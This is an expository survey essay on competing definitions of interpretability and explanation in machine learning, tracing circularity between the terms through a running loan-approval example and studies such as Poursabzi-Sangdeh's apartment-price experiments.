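| Deductive-nomological | Derive the event by a sound argument that needs at least one law or law-like premise | The program approves everyone with a guarantor. She has one, so it approved her. |
| Inductive-statistical | Show that a statistical law and the facts of the case make the event more probable | The program approves three in four kinds of applicant with no past default, but only five in eight overall. She has no past default. |
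| Causal-mechanical | Cite the causal processes and interactions that led to the event | Her answers passed through the computer as signals, and the signal for the guarantor switched the output to "approve". |
| New mechanist | Identify the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, without gaps | One part checks income and past defaults together, another checks for a guarantor, and a third approves if either check succeeds. |

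Erasmus and colleagues give the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. A deductive explanation of one result would deduce it from every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. An inductive explanation would account for why the network is usually right. In testing, the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories, and Erasmus and colleagues would explain this by citing the training procedure and the 41,479 training mammograms.

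None of the four accounts requires anyone to understand the explanation, so together they provide a base clause that mentions neither understanding nor interpretability. They also support what Erasmus and colleagues call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complex does not make the event any less explainable. Suppose a set of laws $L$ and observations $O$ together entail an event $x$. If a longer list of laws entails $L$, the event still follows:

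$$L_1, \dots, L_n \vdash L \quad\text{and}\quad L, O \vdash x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_1, \dots, L_n, O \vdash x$$

In the loan example, the four table rows for applicants with a guarantor entail that the program approves everyone with a guarantor. Replacing that general statement with the four rows makes the argument longer, but it remains valid. It would still be valid with 30 inputs, when the replacement could take half a billion rows. Similar reasoning applies to the other accounts, since a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

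On this view, a complex network is as explainable as a simple one, but its explanations are harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues therefore think the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understandability.

The four accounts give different results for the bank's two programs. The deductive argument in the table is sound for both, because both approve everyone with a guarantor. The mechanism in the last row fits only the routes program. Erasmus and colleagues allow researchers to choose whichever account suits their purpose, but two researchers who choose different accounts could disagree about whether the programs have the same explanation.

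*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes that most philosophical work on explaining machine learning models uses theories of scientific explanation and leaves out the models' abstract, mathematical side. These accounts treat a network like a natural phenomenon, although it is also a mathematical function. A critic could doubt that "The program approves everyone with a guarantor" is law-like enough for a deductive explanation, since it is a fact about one program and is true because of how the bank wrote that program.

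### Whether complexity can destroy an explanation

Some philosophers hold that an explanation must suit its audience, so an argument with half a billion premises explains nothing to anyone. Erasmus and colleagues reply that having an explanation is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. For example, a student can repeat a correct explanation before understanding it.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. Unlike the previous objection, this one does not depend on the audience. On Kitcher's account, a theory explains more when it derives a wider range of conclusions from fewer patterns of argument, and those patterns place stricter limits on what can fill them. Newton's laws do well because a few equations cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network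 has strict patterns, but it covers only breast images and needs a huge number of weights as premises. Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable in this sense.

This account gives a reason to reject the billion-row loan table, which is that the table needs a separate premise for every decision. That reason doesn't refer to what people can understand. However, the account has no clear cut-off. Prasetya concedes that any limit on the number of premises would be arbitrary, and even the bank's short rule covers a much narrower range of events than Newton's laws.

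Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. They add that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research is unified to some extent. For example, researchers use the same 18-layer design for many image tasks. The two sides disagree about whether an argument outside the most unifying set can count as an explanation. If it cannot, Prasetya's objection stands. Neither side defines explanation in terms of interpretability.

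### Interpretation as a clearer explanation

Erasmus and colleagues define explanation separately, then define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation. They distinguish several methods of interpretation, which the loan model can illustrate.

- **Total interpretation** changes every part of the explanation. If the bank's file labels its columns *x1*, *x2* and *x3*, an analyst who finds the key can replace *x3* with "guarantor" throughout.
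- **Partial interpretation** keeps the event and explains it in another way, for example by replacing a long deduction with a short one.
- **Local interpretation** covers only some of the original cases. For applicants without a guarantor, the bank's rule reduces to "approve if there is a good income and no past default".
- **Approximation** uses a similar but simpler function, such as "approve whenever there is a guarantor".
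- **Isomorphic interpretation** uses an equivalent structure in a more familiar form. A person who struggles with the requirements formula might follow the routes formula easily.

Approximation causes a difficulty that the paper does not discuss. The result of an interpretation must be an explanation, and a deductive explanation needs true premises. "The program refuses everyone without a guarantor" is false for one kind of applicant, so it cannot deductively explain a refusal. It can be rewritten as the statistical claim that the program refuses three of the four kinds of applicant without a guarantor, compared with three in eight overall. That satisfies the inductive account, but it no longer explains why a refused applicant was not the exception.

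Requiring a "more understandable" explanation also means that the bank's rule would not be interpretable if nothing were clearer than it. Erasmus and colleagues say that an explanation people already understand is trivially interpretable, because it gives rise to itself. But no explanation is more understandable than itself, so the definition needs to allow for explanations that are already clear enough.

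They admit that people can use their framework only after deciding which features of explanations provide understanding. Without that decision, nobody can tell whether an interpretation has succeeded. The definition is not circular, because understanding depends on the person, not on interpretability. But two teams could agree that "approve whenever there is a guarantor" is a statistical explanation and still be unable to settle whether it is an interpretation of the full rule.

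### Matching the steps inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define it as producing explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be model-level (about the network itself, not a larger product built around it), ontic (referring to real entities, not just useful simplifications), causal-mechanistic (tracing each step from cause to effect) and falsifiable (open to being proved wrong).

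Like Erasmus and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a kind of interpretability depend on explanation, but they are stricter about which explanations count. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match those inside the model, so matching the model's outputs is not enough.

This standard distinguishes between the bank's two programs, which can refuse the same applicant after different steps. For the applicant with a good income, a past default and no guarantor, an explanation that reports two failed checks matches only the routes program's intermediate results.

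A complete record of a network's operations would match every intermediate result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have reason to want something shorter, because they think good explanations compress what they describe by exploiting its regularities. They do not think compression alone is enough, since a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. Their general account of explanation therefore includes "understand", although the word appears in none of the four conditions.

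They define understanding a phenomenon as grasping an accurate explanation of it. This avoids the old circle because it doesn't define understanding through interpretability. But combined with their account of compression, it creates a smaller circle between explanation and understanding. To avoid that, they would have to stop treating one of the two claims as a definition, or say what grasping an explanation involves without using the word "explanation".

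Whether people can understand a network's mechanisms may also depend on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which matter to a network's behaviour but which humans can never grasp. They propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They offer no argument for it and leave proving or refuting it to future work. If it is false, a researcher might correctly trace how some quantity inside a bank's network affects every loan decision, and confirm this by experiment, without anyone being able to say what the quantity means. That account would meet the four conditions for mechanistic interpretability, but it might fail the requirement that explanations help people understand.

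## Definitions that start from interpretability

It may be better to define interpretability in terms of people if a correct account of a network can leave everyone confused. Several authors define it as something a person can do with a model or understand about it. An explanation can then be whatever gives a person that ability. These definitions are not circular as long as people can test for the ability without first deciding what counts as an explanation.

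### Predicting a model's results

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, developed a method that summarises large collections of data by picking out prototypes, which are typical cases, and criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes fail to represent. In a pilot study, the selected examples helped people understand and reason about the data. This work treats a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", a definition that later papers quote.

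A bank could test this by showing a loan officer some applicants and comparing her guesses with the program's decisions. Explanation could come next. Let $s_h(f)$ be the share of $f$'s decisions that person $h$ predicts correctly, and $s_h(f \mid y)$ her share after reading the text $y$:

$$E(y,f,h) \iff s_h(f \mid y) > s_h(f)$$

An officer who first guesses "approve" every time is right about five of the eight kinds of applicant. After reading "approve whenever there is a guarantor", she is right about seven. The rule is therefore an explanation for her, and the two teams who disagreed about it could settle it by experiment. But the definition is broad enough to count "approve everyone" as an explanation for anyone who had been guessing at random, because it raises their expected score from four to five. It also implies that no text can explain the program to the employee who wrote it, since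 she already predicts all eight correctly.

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato points out that the definition depends on whether the user may use tools to predict a network's output. If tools are allowed, she can run an identical copy of the network, which makes every network perfectly interpretable. But most modern science depends on instruments, so it would be uninterpretable without them. Scorzato thinks the definition works for image recognition, where everyone takes human vision to be the tool. In other fields, researchers could specify the tools and a time limit, though two studies with different limits might then disagree about the same model.

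### Understanding the cause of a decision

Other authors ask for more than correct predictions. Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations. Miller (2017) also credits them with defining interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Later authors usually quote this second wording from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people explain things to each other.

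Miller considers explanation only one way to reach this understanding. A person might also reach it by introspection, or because developers designed the decisions to be easy to understand. He follows Lipton in calling explanation post hoc interpretability, and he treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. These remarks sound circular together, but his definition of interpretability mentions only causes and understanding, and elsewhere he defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question.

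The definition assumes that observers can tell what caused a decision. Miller recommends Halpern and Pearl's account of causation. In his informal summary, a set of facts caused an event if the facts and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred had those facts been different in some way, and the set contains nothing irrelevant.

The bank approves the applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor. It would refuse her if she lost either the good income or the clean record, so each is a cause of the approval. If an applicant also has a guarantor, no single change would lead to a refusal. The bank would refuse her only if she lost the guarantor and either the good income or the clean record. According to Miller's summary, each of those pairs is a cause.

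Hardly anyone who asked why the bank approved her would expect to hear about such a pair. Miller himself reports that people rarely want a complete cause and instead select one or two factors, often with some bias. "Understanding the cause" could therefore mean knowing every cause that meets the formal conditions, or knowing the one a particular person would pick.

Scorzato instead defines the causes of a model's predictions as all the assumptions needed to reproduce them. He leaves out the step-by-step mechanism because scientists cannot follow the millions of operations in their own simulations either, and a few equations determine all of those operations. Researchers have no such equations for a deep network. They don't know which details matter, so they may have to count billions of parameters, and even the training data, among its assumptions. Scorzato measures interpretability by how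 simple the assumptions are, so that his definition doesn't depend on the word "understanding" or on anyone's skills.

Scorzato requires the assumptions to refer to things that people can measure. Without this requirement, one could cheat his measure by inventing a word. If a "p-cat" is any picture that the network labels "cat", the classifier reduces to "label every p-cat a cat". The word "p-cat" fails the requirement because nobody can measure whether a picture is a p-cat by looking at it. Adversarial attacks show that a change too small to see can turn a p-cat into a p-dog.

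Scorzato's definition avoids circularity by not considering who the reader is, so a short formula gets the same score whether the reader is a mathematician or an applicant who never learned algebra. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, instead defines a model's interpretability as a given person's capacity to understand its decision process from the model alone, and accepts that this makes interpretability a matter of opinion.

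For Leblanc, an explanation presents information that the model does not show. Even a readable model leaves a lot out. His example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have almost the same regression line but look very different when graphed. Someone who has only the line cannot tell which data set produced it. On this view, a perfectly interpretable model can still need explaining, and neither term is defined using the other.

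### Translating and reasoning

Barbiero and different co-authors turn prediction into an exact condition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They consider a user who reasons about the same cases as the model but in her own vocabulary. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's symbols into her words. The model is interpretable for this user, by this translation, if and only if for every input $x$:

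$$h(\tau(x)) = \tau(m(x))$$

They draw the condition as a square. The model's inputs are at the top left and its outputs at the top right, joined by an arrow for $m$. The user's versions of both are directly below, joined by an arrow for $h$, and an arrow for the translation runs down each side. A user can get from the top left to the bottom right by running the model and translating its output, or by translating the input and working out the answer herself. The model is interpretable if both paths always lead to the same answer, which they call inference equivariance.

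Suppose the bank's file stores each applicant as three digits and each decision as 1 or 0. An applicant with a good income, a past default and no guarantor is (1, 0, 0). The program returns 0, which translates as "refuse". An officer who knows the bank's rule can instead translate (1, 0, 0) as "good income, past default, no guarantor" and conclude "refuse" herself. The two answers match for this applicant and for the other seven combinations of digits, so the program is interpretable for her.

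The condition contains neither "explain" nor "understand", so it is not circular. It also makes every function interpretable in principle, since a person needs only a suitable translation and way of reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues accept this, but add that not every user will find every function easy. They also accept that interpretability comes in degrees. For example, an officer who believes the bank approves only people with guarantors will get the right answer in seven rows, so the program is partly interpretable for her.

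A complete check soon becomes impossible, for the same reason that the loan table grew to a billion rows. A picture of 100 black or white pixels needs about $10^{30}$ rows, which is more than anyone could check. The paper mistakenly claims that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about $10^{80}$.

Barbiero and colleagues shorten the check by replacing the inputs with a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the decision. If a program receives 30 answers but uses only income, past default and guarantor, eight rows are enough. But somebody must first establish that the other 27 answers make no difference, and a person who can see only outputs would have to check all $2^{30}$ rows to be certain.

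The translation can also go wrong, for example by turning both good and low incomes into "good income". The officer would then receive identical descriptions of two applicants whom the bank treats differently, and she would be wrong about at least one of them. The check would reveal that mistake, but it can miss others. Because the bank's rule treats a good income and a clean record the same way, an officer who swapped the labels of those two columns would still predict all eight decisions correctly. But she would tell the applicant with a good income and a past default that her income was too low.

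The paper describes the same problem with number concepts whose names are swapped. When several translations pass the check, developers need more information to choose the right one. They can set the meanings before training or investigate them afterwards.

Barbiero and colleagues treat an explanation as a selection of rows from the model's table. Someone who learns that an applicant has a guarantor can ignore four rows, and the other four all end in approval, so "She has a guarantor" is a good explanation of the approval. But someone who learns all three answers selects a single row, which only repeats the decision. A definition of this kind therefore still needs a way to tell informative selections from trivial ones.

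Proxy models require two checks, one between the original model and the proxy and another between the proxy and the user. Barbiero and colleagues therefore think post hoc methods complicate interpretability.

### Explaining as making something more interpretable

Ciatto and colleagues (2020) define explaining an object as mapping it to a more interpretable one, as when an analyst replaces a neural network with a decision tree. Anyone applying this definition must be able to rank objects by interpretability without relying on which object explains which.

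*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) draws a ranking from Miller's definition, in which one model is more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. Ranking models by how well people predict their outputs can give a different result, even for short rules. Suppose an officer can predict every output of both the rule "approve whenever there is a guarantor" and the bank's full rule. If only correct predictions count, the two rules are equally interpretable, so the short one does not explain the full one. If the time she needs also counts, the short rule probably ranks higher and becomes an explanation.

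People can also rank the same two objects in opposite orders. A programmer might find ten lines of code clearer than a page of prose, while a lawyer finds the prose clearer. Rewriting the prose as code would then explain the bank's policy to the programmer and obscure it for the lawyer. These rankings are consistent if each belongs to a particular audience, but then "this is an explanation" is incomplete until someone names the audience.

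The definition also needs a minimum fidelity, or "approve everyone" would explain the bank's full rule.

### The person who memorises the table

Suppose a new employee memorises the eight rows of the loan table without noticing any pattern. She can predict every decision instantly, so the program is interpretable for her by Kim and colleagues' definition, and it also passes the test of the square. But she doesn't seem to know why the bank approves anyone.

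Miller's definition looks better able to exclude her, but that depends on what "cause" means. If the causes of a decision are facts about the applicant, she can find them by comparing rows from memory. For example, she can recall that the bank refused the applicant with a good income, a past default and no guarantor, and that a clean record alone would have changed the result. If the causes include the steps inside the program, she does not know those steps, because the table is the same whether the bank runs the program with two routes to approval or the one with two requirements.

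*Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives a possible answer, which Barbiero and colleagues call functional transparency. A user should be able to change the model's parameters, or even its structure, and still reach the same results as the altered model. The bank could delete "or *c*" from one of the two requirements and ask the employee what the program now does. She could work it out if she knew the formula, but not from the old table.

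She could pass this test too by memorising more. The bank can keep or delete the "or *c*" in each requirement, which gives four versions of the program and 32 rows. Someone with a good enough memory could pass any test with a finite list of questions. But nobody can memorise the billion rows of a much larger model, so a person who correctly predicts a large random sample of them must be using some shorter method. That method may still be the wrong one, like the earlier proxy that relied on applicants' ages.

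### Whether understanding already contains explanation

The employee's case suggests that interpretability requires understanding as well as correct answers. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it, which is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi say. Combined with the definitions by Miller and by Ciatto and colleagues, his view produces a longer circle:

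1. A model is interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the cause of its decisions.
2. To understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it.
3. To explain something is to map it to a more interpretable object.

Replacing line 3 with Miller's definition of explanation, an "answer to a why-question", would break the circle. So would any of the four philosophical accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues apply to neural networks. But interpretability would then depend on explanation, so the attempt to start from interpretability would fail.

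Other philosophers, including Henk de Regt, reply that understanding is an ability. As Scorzato reports, de Regt and Dieks (2005) observe that experts can often tell, without doing the calculation, how changing a model's assumptions would affect its results. A loan officer has a modest version of this ability if she sees at once that dropping the condition about past defaults would let more people borrow (the bank would approve six kinds of applicant instead of five). The employee who memorised the table could not predict this, because the table does not show the rule's conditions.

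The bank can test this ability without deciding where it comes from. A follower of Strevens could say that the officer has it only because she has already grasped an explanation. Even if that is true, the definition of interpretability can refer to what she can do and leave the source of the ability open.

Some evidence also counts against tying understanding so closely to correct explanations. Miller cites work by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showing that people who try to explain something can come to understand it better even when they fail to find the correct explanation. Strevens's followers might answer that these people grasped a correct explanation of part of it.

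Even experts can foresee the effects of only some changes, so a definition based on this ability must specify for which changes a person must foresee the effects, and how accurately.

### What people could do with simple models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a hidden property that nobody can measure directly. Researchers can instead vary things that might influence it, such as the number of features, and measure what people can then do. They tested several such abilities.

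Their four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, while for others the model was a black box. For nearly all of the apartments, every participant saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

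In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it and $u_a$ her own estimate, the two main measures were:

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the lowest simulation error ($p < 0.001$). But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box ($p = 0.5$). Following it would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

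The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not ($p = 0.003$). For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly.

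The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that certain apartments were unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before ($p < 0.001$). With the warning, the difference was not significant.

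| Ability | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Best with two features and visible weights (experiments 1 and 2) |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between two features with visible weights and the eight-feature black box (experiments 1 to 3) |
| Correcting a serious error | Worse with visible weights in experiments 1 and 2, and in 4 without a warning; no significant difference in 3, or in 4 with a warning |

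These 2018 results cover only laypeople, linear models and a single task, and doctors or engineers might behave differently. They still count against assuming that a model is interpretable because it belongs to a familiar class. People found the output of the eight-feature linear model harder to predict when they could see its weights than when the weights were hidden.

The ranking that Ciatto and colleagues' definition needs can also depend on whether interpretability means the ability to predict a model's output or the ability to notice its mistakes. In the experiments, showing participants the weights of the two-feature model made them better at predicting its output, but in three of the four experiments it made them worse at noticing its mistakes, at least when nobody warned them. A bank that wants its officers to anticipate the program's decisions could therefore rank the two presentations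 in the opposite order from a bank that wants its officers to catch the program's errors.

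## Giving the two words separate meanings, or dropping them

Both banks could say what they want their officers to do without using the word "interpretable". One response to the circular definition is to always state the aim this way and drop the disputed words. A less drastic response is to keep "interpretability" and "explanation" but apply them to different things, so that neither definition depends on the other.

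### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly. She uses "explanation" for a second model that someone builds to imitate a black box. The rule "approve whenever there is a guarantor" is an explanation if an analyst fitted it to the bank's program afterwards. If a smaller bank made its decisions by that rule, the rule would be an interpretable model.

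*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes Rudin's definition of an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. One such constraint is monotonicity. In lending, this could mean that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, which is true of the loan rule.

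This definition avoids the circle because it does not mention explaining, but it is too broad. A neural network with millions of parameters can obey monotonicity, and nobody could read it. *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, gives a narrower definition, in which an interpretable model has explicit decision logic and stays within "human-scale complexity". That excludes the network, though somebody still has to decide how much complexity a human can manage.

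Rudin's definition of explanation, as Broniatowski quotes it, describes a second model "created to explain" the first. The phrase repeats the word it should define, but "imitate" could replace "explain" with little loss. It is harder to decide whether the imitation has to be readable. If it doesn't, a second deep network trained to copy the first is an explanation. If it does, explanation depends on interpretability, but this is not circular here because interpretability does not depend on explanation.

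Rudin herself calls the term "explanation" misleading. Leblanc quotes one of her reasons for distrusting such explanations, which is that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, so nobody would need the original. He concludes that explanations are necessarily wrong. This is plausible for a proxy of a whole model, but less so for a statement like "the bank approved her because she has a guarantor", which can be true even though it leaves out most of the program.

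The split also departs from ordinary speech. An employee who reads the bank's rule to a refused applicant and points out the conditions she failed has explained the refusal without using a second model. Leblanc holds that readable models can need explaining too. He accepts Rudin's sense of "interpretable" and borrows his definition of "explainability" from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. That definition requires a proxy that humans can comprehend, so both of his definitions rely on what a person can understand.

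### What an output means and how it came about

In his report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski distinguishes the two words differently. Interpretation is a person's ability to make sense of an output, given their goals, values and background knowledge, so that they can decide what to do. Explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

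He bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people form several mental representations of the same thing at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact details, while a gist keeps the simple meaning. According to the theory, people prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still lets them tell their options apart.

Understanding the gist of a figure can require more knowledge than reading the figure itself. Broniatowski imagines several programs that sort online behaviour into two classes, one of which is 26.7% accurate. A novice would rank that program last, but a computer scientist would notice that swapping its two labels raises its accuracy to 73.3%, whereas a program with 52.4% accuracy barely beats a coin toss.

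His main example is a program that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The explanation lists the weights in the program's logistic regression and shows that putting the applicant's data into the equation gives a probability of success below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, and could remedy this by establishing one. The applicant needs no knowledge of machine learning to follow the interpretation, only some idea of why landlords care about rental histories.

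Neither definition contains the other word, so this split removes the circle, but the boundary between the two is less clear. Broniatowski adds that a person asked to explain the rejection might say that the applicant has no rental history and that such applicants are riskier. He counts this as a causal explanation, although it cites the same fact as the interpretation and implies the same remedy.

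Broniatowski justifies interpretations by the purpose of the system and explanations by its technical process, but an interpretation can also depend on the technical process. For example, advising a refused applicant to establish a rental history is only good advice if the program gives weight to rental histories. If the program refused the applicant because of a low income, the applicant could rent elsewhere for two years and be refused again.

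The psychological evidence gives limited support to the choice of words. Much of it concerns how people handle numbers, and Broniatowski cites preliminary data for the distinction between interpreting and explaining a model's output. Even strong evidence for two mental processes would not settle which of them researchers should call "explanation".

### Five capacities instead of two

Zhong draws a finer distinction between the words in the GFGE (General Framework for Generating Explanations) paper. An event, a model or an account is interpretable to the extent that someone observing it can gain a meaningful understanding from it. Explainability is the ability to build and convey an account meant to help someone understand an event or outcome. Applied to AI systems, these definitions yield five capacities.

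| Capacity | What it requires | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of data | An observer can assign meaning to the inputs | An analyst knows that *x3* records a guarantor |
| Interpretability of a model | An observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question | A developer can follow the two routes to approval |
| Explainability of a result | Someone can construct an account of an output for a given question and audience | The bank can tell an applicant that a past default and the lack of a guarantor led to her refusal |
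| Post-hoc interpretability | An additional method can derive information about the trained model | An analyst can fit a LIME formula to the program's outputs |
| Interpretability of an explanation | The recipient can understand the account | The applicant grasps that finding a guarantor would help |

The phrase in the last row describes a sequence of acts, though joining the two words seems to make the definitions circular again. An analyst makes sense of the evidence and gives an account of it to someone else, who then makes sense of the account. Zhong says the definitions assign roles to these acts and do not sort systems into separate classes.

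Under the circular definitions, a researcher had to know whether a rule was interpretable before calling it an explanation. Under Zhong's definition, the researcher only has to know that somebody offered the rule to make something understandable, which removes the circle. A rule that baffles the applicant is still an explanation, but one with low interpretability. The definition is also easy to meet, because "approve everyone" qualifies if an analyst offers it in good faith. Zhong leaves accuracy and usefulness to separate tests.

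Most of these definitions rely on "understand" or "meaningful". Zhong accepts that both depend on a person's task and background, and presents the definitions as working concepts, not scales of measurement. The paper also uses "interpret" in the names of parts of its framework, such as "InterpretData", so Zhong has to warn that running one of these computations is not the same as a person interpreting something.

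Two older proposals make interpretability depend on explanation, or something close to it, but not the reverse. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines explainability as how far a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and interpretability as how much information a person gains and can use from those explanations and from whatever else the system reveals. In *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, explainability means providing insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience already knows.

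Each split works within its own paper, but the circle mostly arose when readers combined definitions from different papers, and each new split gives them more definitions to combine. Someone who takes "interpretability" from *Interpretable to Whom?* and "explanation" from Lundberg and Lee ends up with the circle again. The new definitions also conflict. Rudin calls a proxy fitted to a black box an explanation, while Zhong calls the ability to produce such a proxy post-hoc interpretability. If a developer can follow the steps of the bank's program, the program is interpretable in Zhong's sense, but a description of those steps is an explanation in Broniatowski's.

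### Stating the aim instead

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether the field needs these concepts at all. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her article of the same name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The terms are unclear. "Interpretable" roughly means understandable to the people who use a system, but that leaves open what "understandable" means for an algorithm. It also leaves open what people should understand: the prediction, the inner workings or the justification.
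2. Describing how an algorithm reached a result does not supply the justification. A person who is asked why they gave an answer does not reply by describing how their neurons fired.
3. People mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy.
4. There may be other means to the same ends.
5. Researchers should therefore state their problems in terms of those ends and use whatever tools achieve them.

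The fourth premise is easy to support for fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and none of them has both a good income and a clean record. If 50 of the men and 30 of the women have guarantors, the bank approves 50 men and 30 women. Anyone with the applicants' records can find this gap by counting, even if the program is secret, but reading the rule isn't enough because it never mentions sex. Leblanc argues more generally that harmless-looking features can carry information about sensitive ones, and that researchers therefore mostly demonstrate fairness with statistics.

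The third premise is only that interpretability is *mostly* a means, so the conclusion does not cover every case. *Position* allows that understanding what a model does may itself be the goal. A scientist with that goal cannot replace it with one that is easier to measure.

A more practical reply is that some purposes require an explanation. Suppose the bank rejects a woman's application because of a default by someone else with the same name. To know what to dispute, she has to learn that the default counted against her. She could not learn this from statistics showing that the bank treats women fairly or that its program is right 95% of the time.

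The law already reflects this need. Broniatowski quotes American credit rules, which require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". He also quotes a passage of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, that mentions obtaining an explanation of a decision alongside challenging it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write that banks must therefore be able to give a refused customer a clear and understandable reason, and that adopting AI makes it harder for them to give stable and trustworthy explanations.

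Krishnan's position can accommodate much of this reply. The bank could state the requirement as a task in which a refused applicant must be able to identify each recorded fact whose correction would have led to approval. The bank can test whether applicants succeed, and it needs no general definition of explanation to do so. For an applicant to contest a decision, then, the bank does have to explain something, but it may not have to settle what all explanations have in common. Gilpin and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2022 paper, where they first asked what an explanation is for.

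Stating the purpose is risky if it becomes part of the definition. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of such definitions, recommends that they begin with the relationship between people and systems that explainability should establish. It also points out that presenting explainability as a way to foster trust implies that explanations increase trust. This claim about people needs evidence, so a definition containing it would violate conservativeness, as did the bank's definition of solid applicants as people who repay.

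In a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan says her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts." Pedeferri draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the first premise, and thinks people must first agree on what they mean by "explanation".

### How people use the words

Three recent studies indicate how far the field is from such an agreement. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 who work on explaining programs that process text. The interviews took place by video between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper lists ten participants from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section gives nine and six.

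The interviewers asked each of the 15 people to define the two terms and tell them apart. Seven said the terms were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, regardless of its inner workings, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model itself, including those workings. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people called the terms interchangeable but still connected explainability with outputs regardless of inner workings.

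These answers are almost the opposite of the definitions in the NIST report, where "explanation" refers to the mechanism. An interviewee who asked for "interpretability" would probably expect details of the model's internals, but someone following Broniatowski would provide a plain statement of what the output means for the user.

Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used the terms more consistently than researchers did. Most participants wanted common definitions. The sample was a small group of volunteers from one branch of AI, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from the percentages. They believe that disagreement over definitions can hinder the use of explanation methods in practice, but they did not measure this. Eleven of the 15 found their current methods insufficient, but that could equally be because of slow software or the lack of accepted ways to test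 an explanation, both of which came up in the interviews.

The first of two kinds of evidence in *Position* is a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Its researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper. It found that 11% of the papers claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability, while 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution. To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 of them (88%). That is about one check for each of the 20 questions, so the 11% is a rough figure. It also leaves out definitions in ordinary words, which can be usable too.

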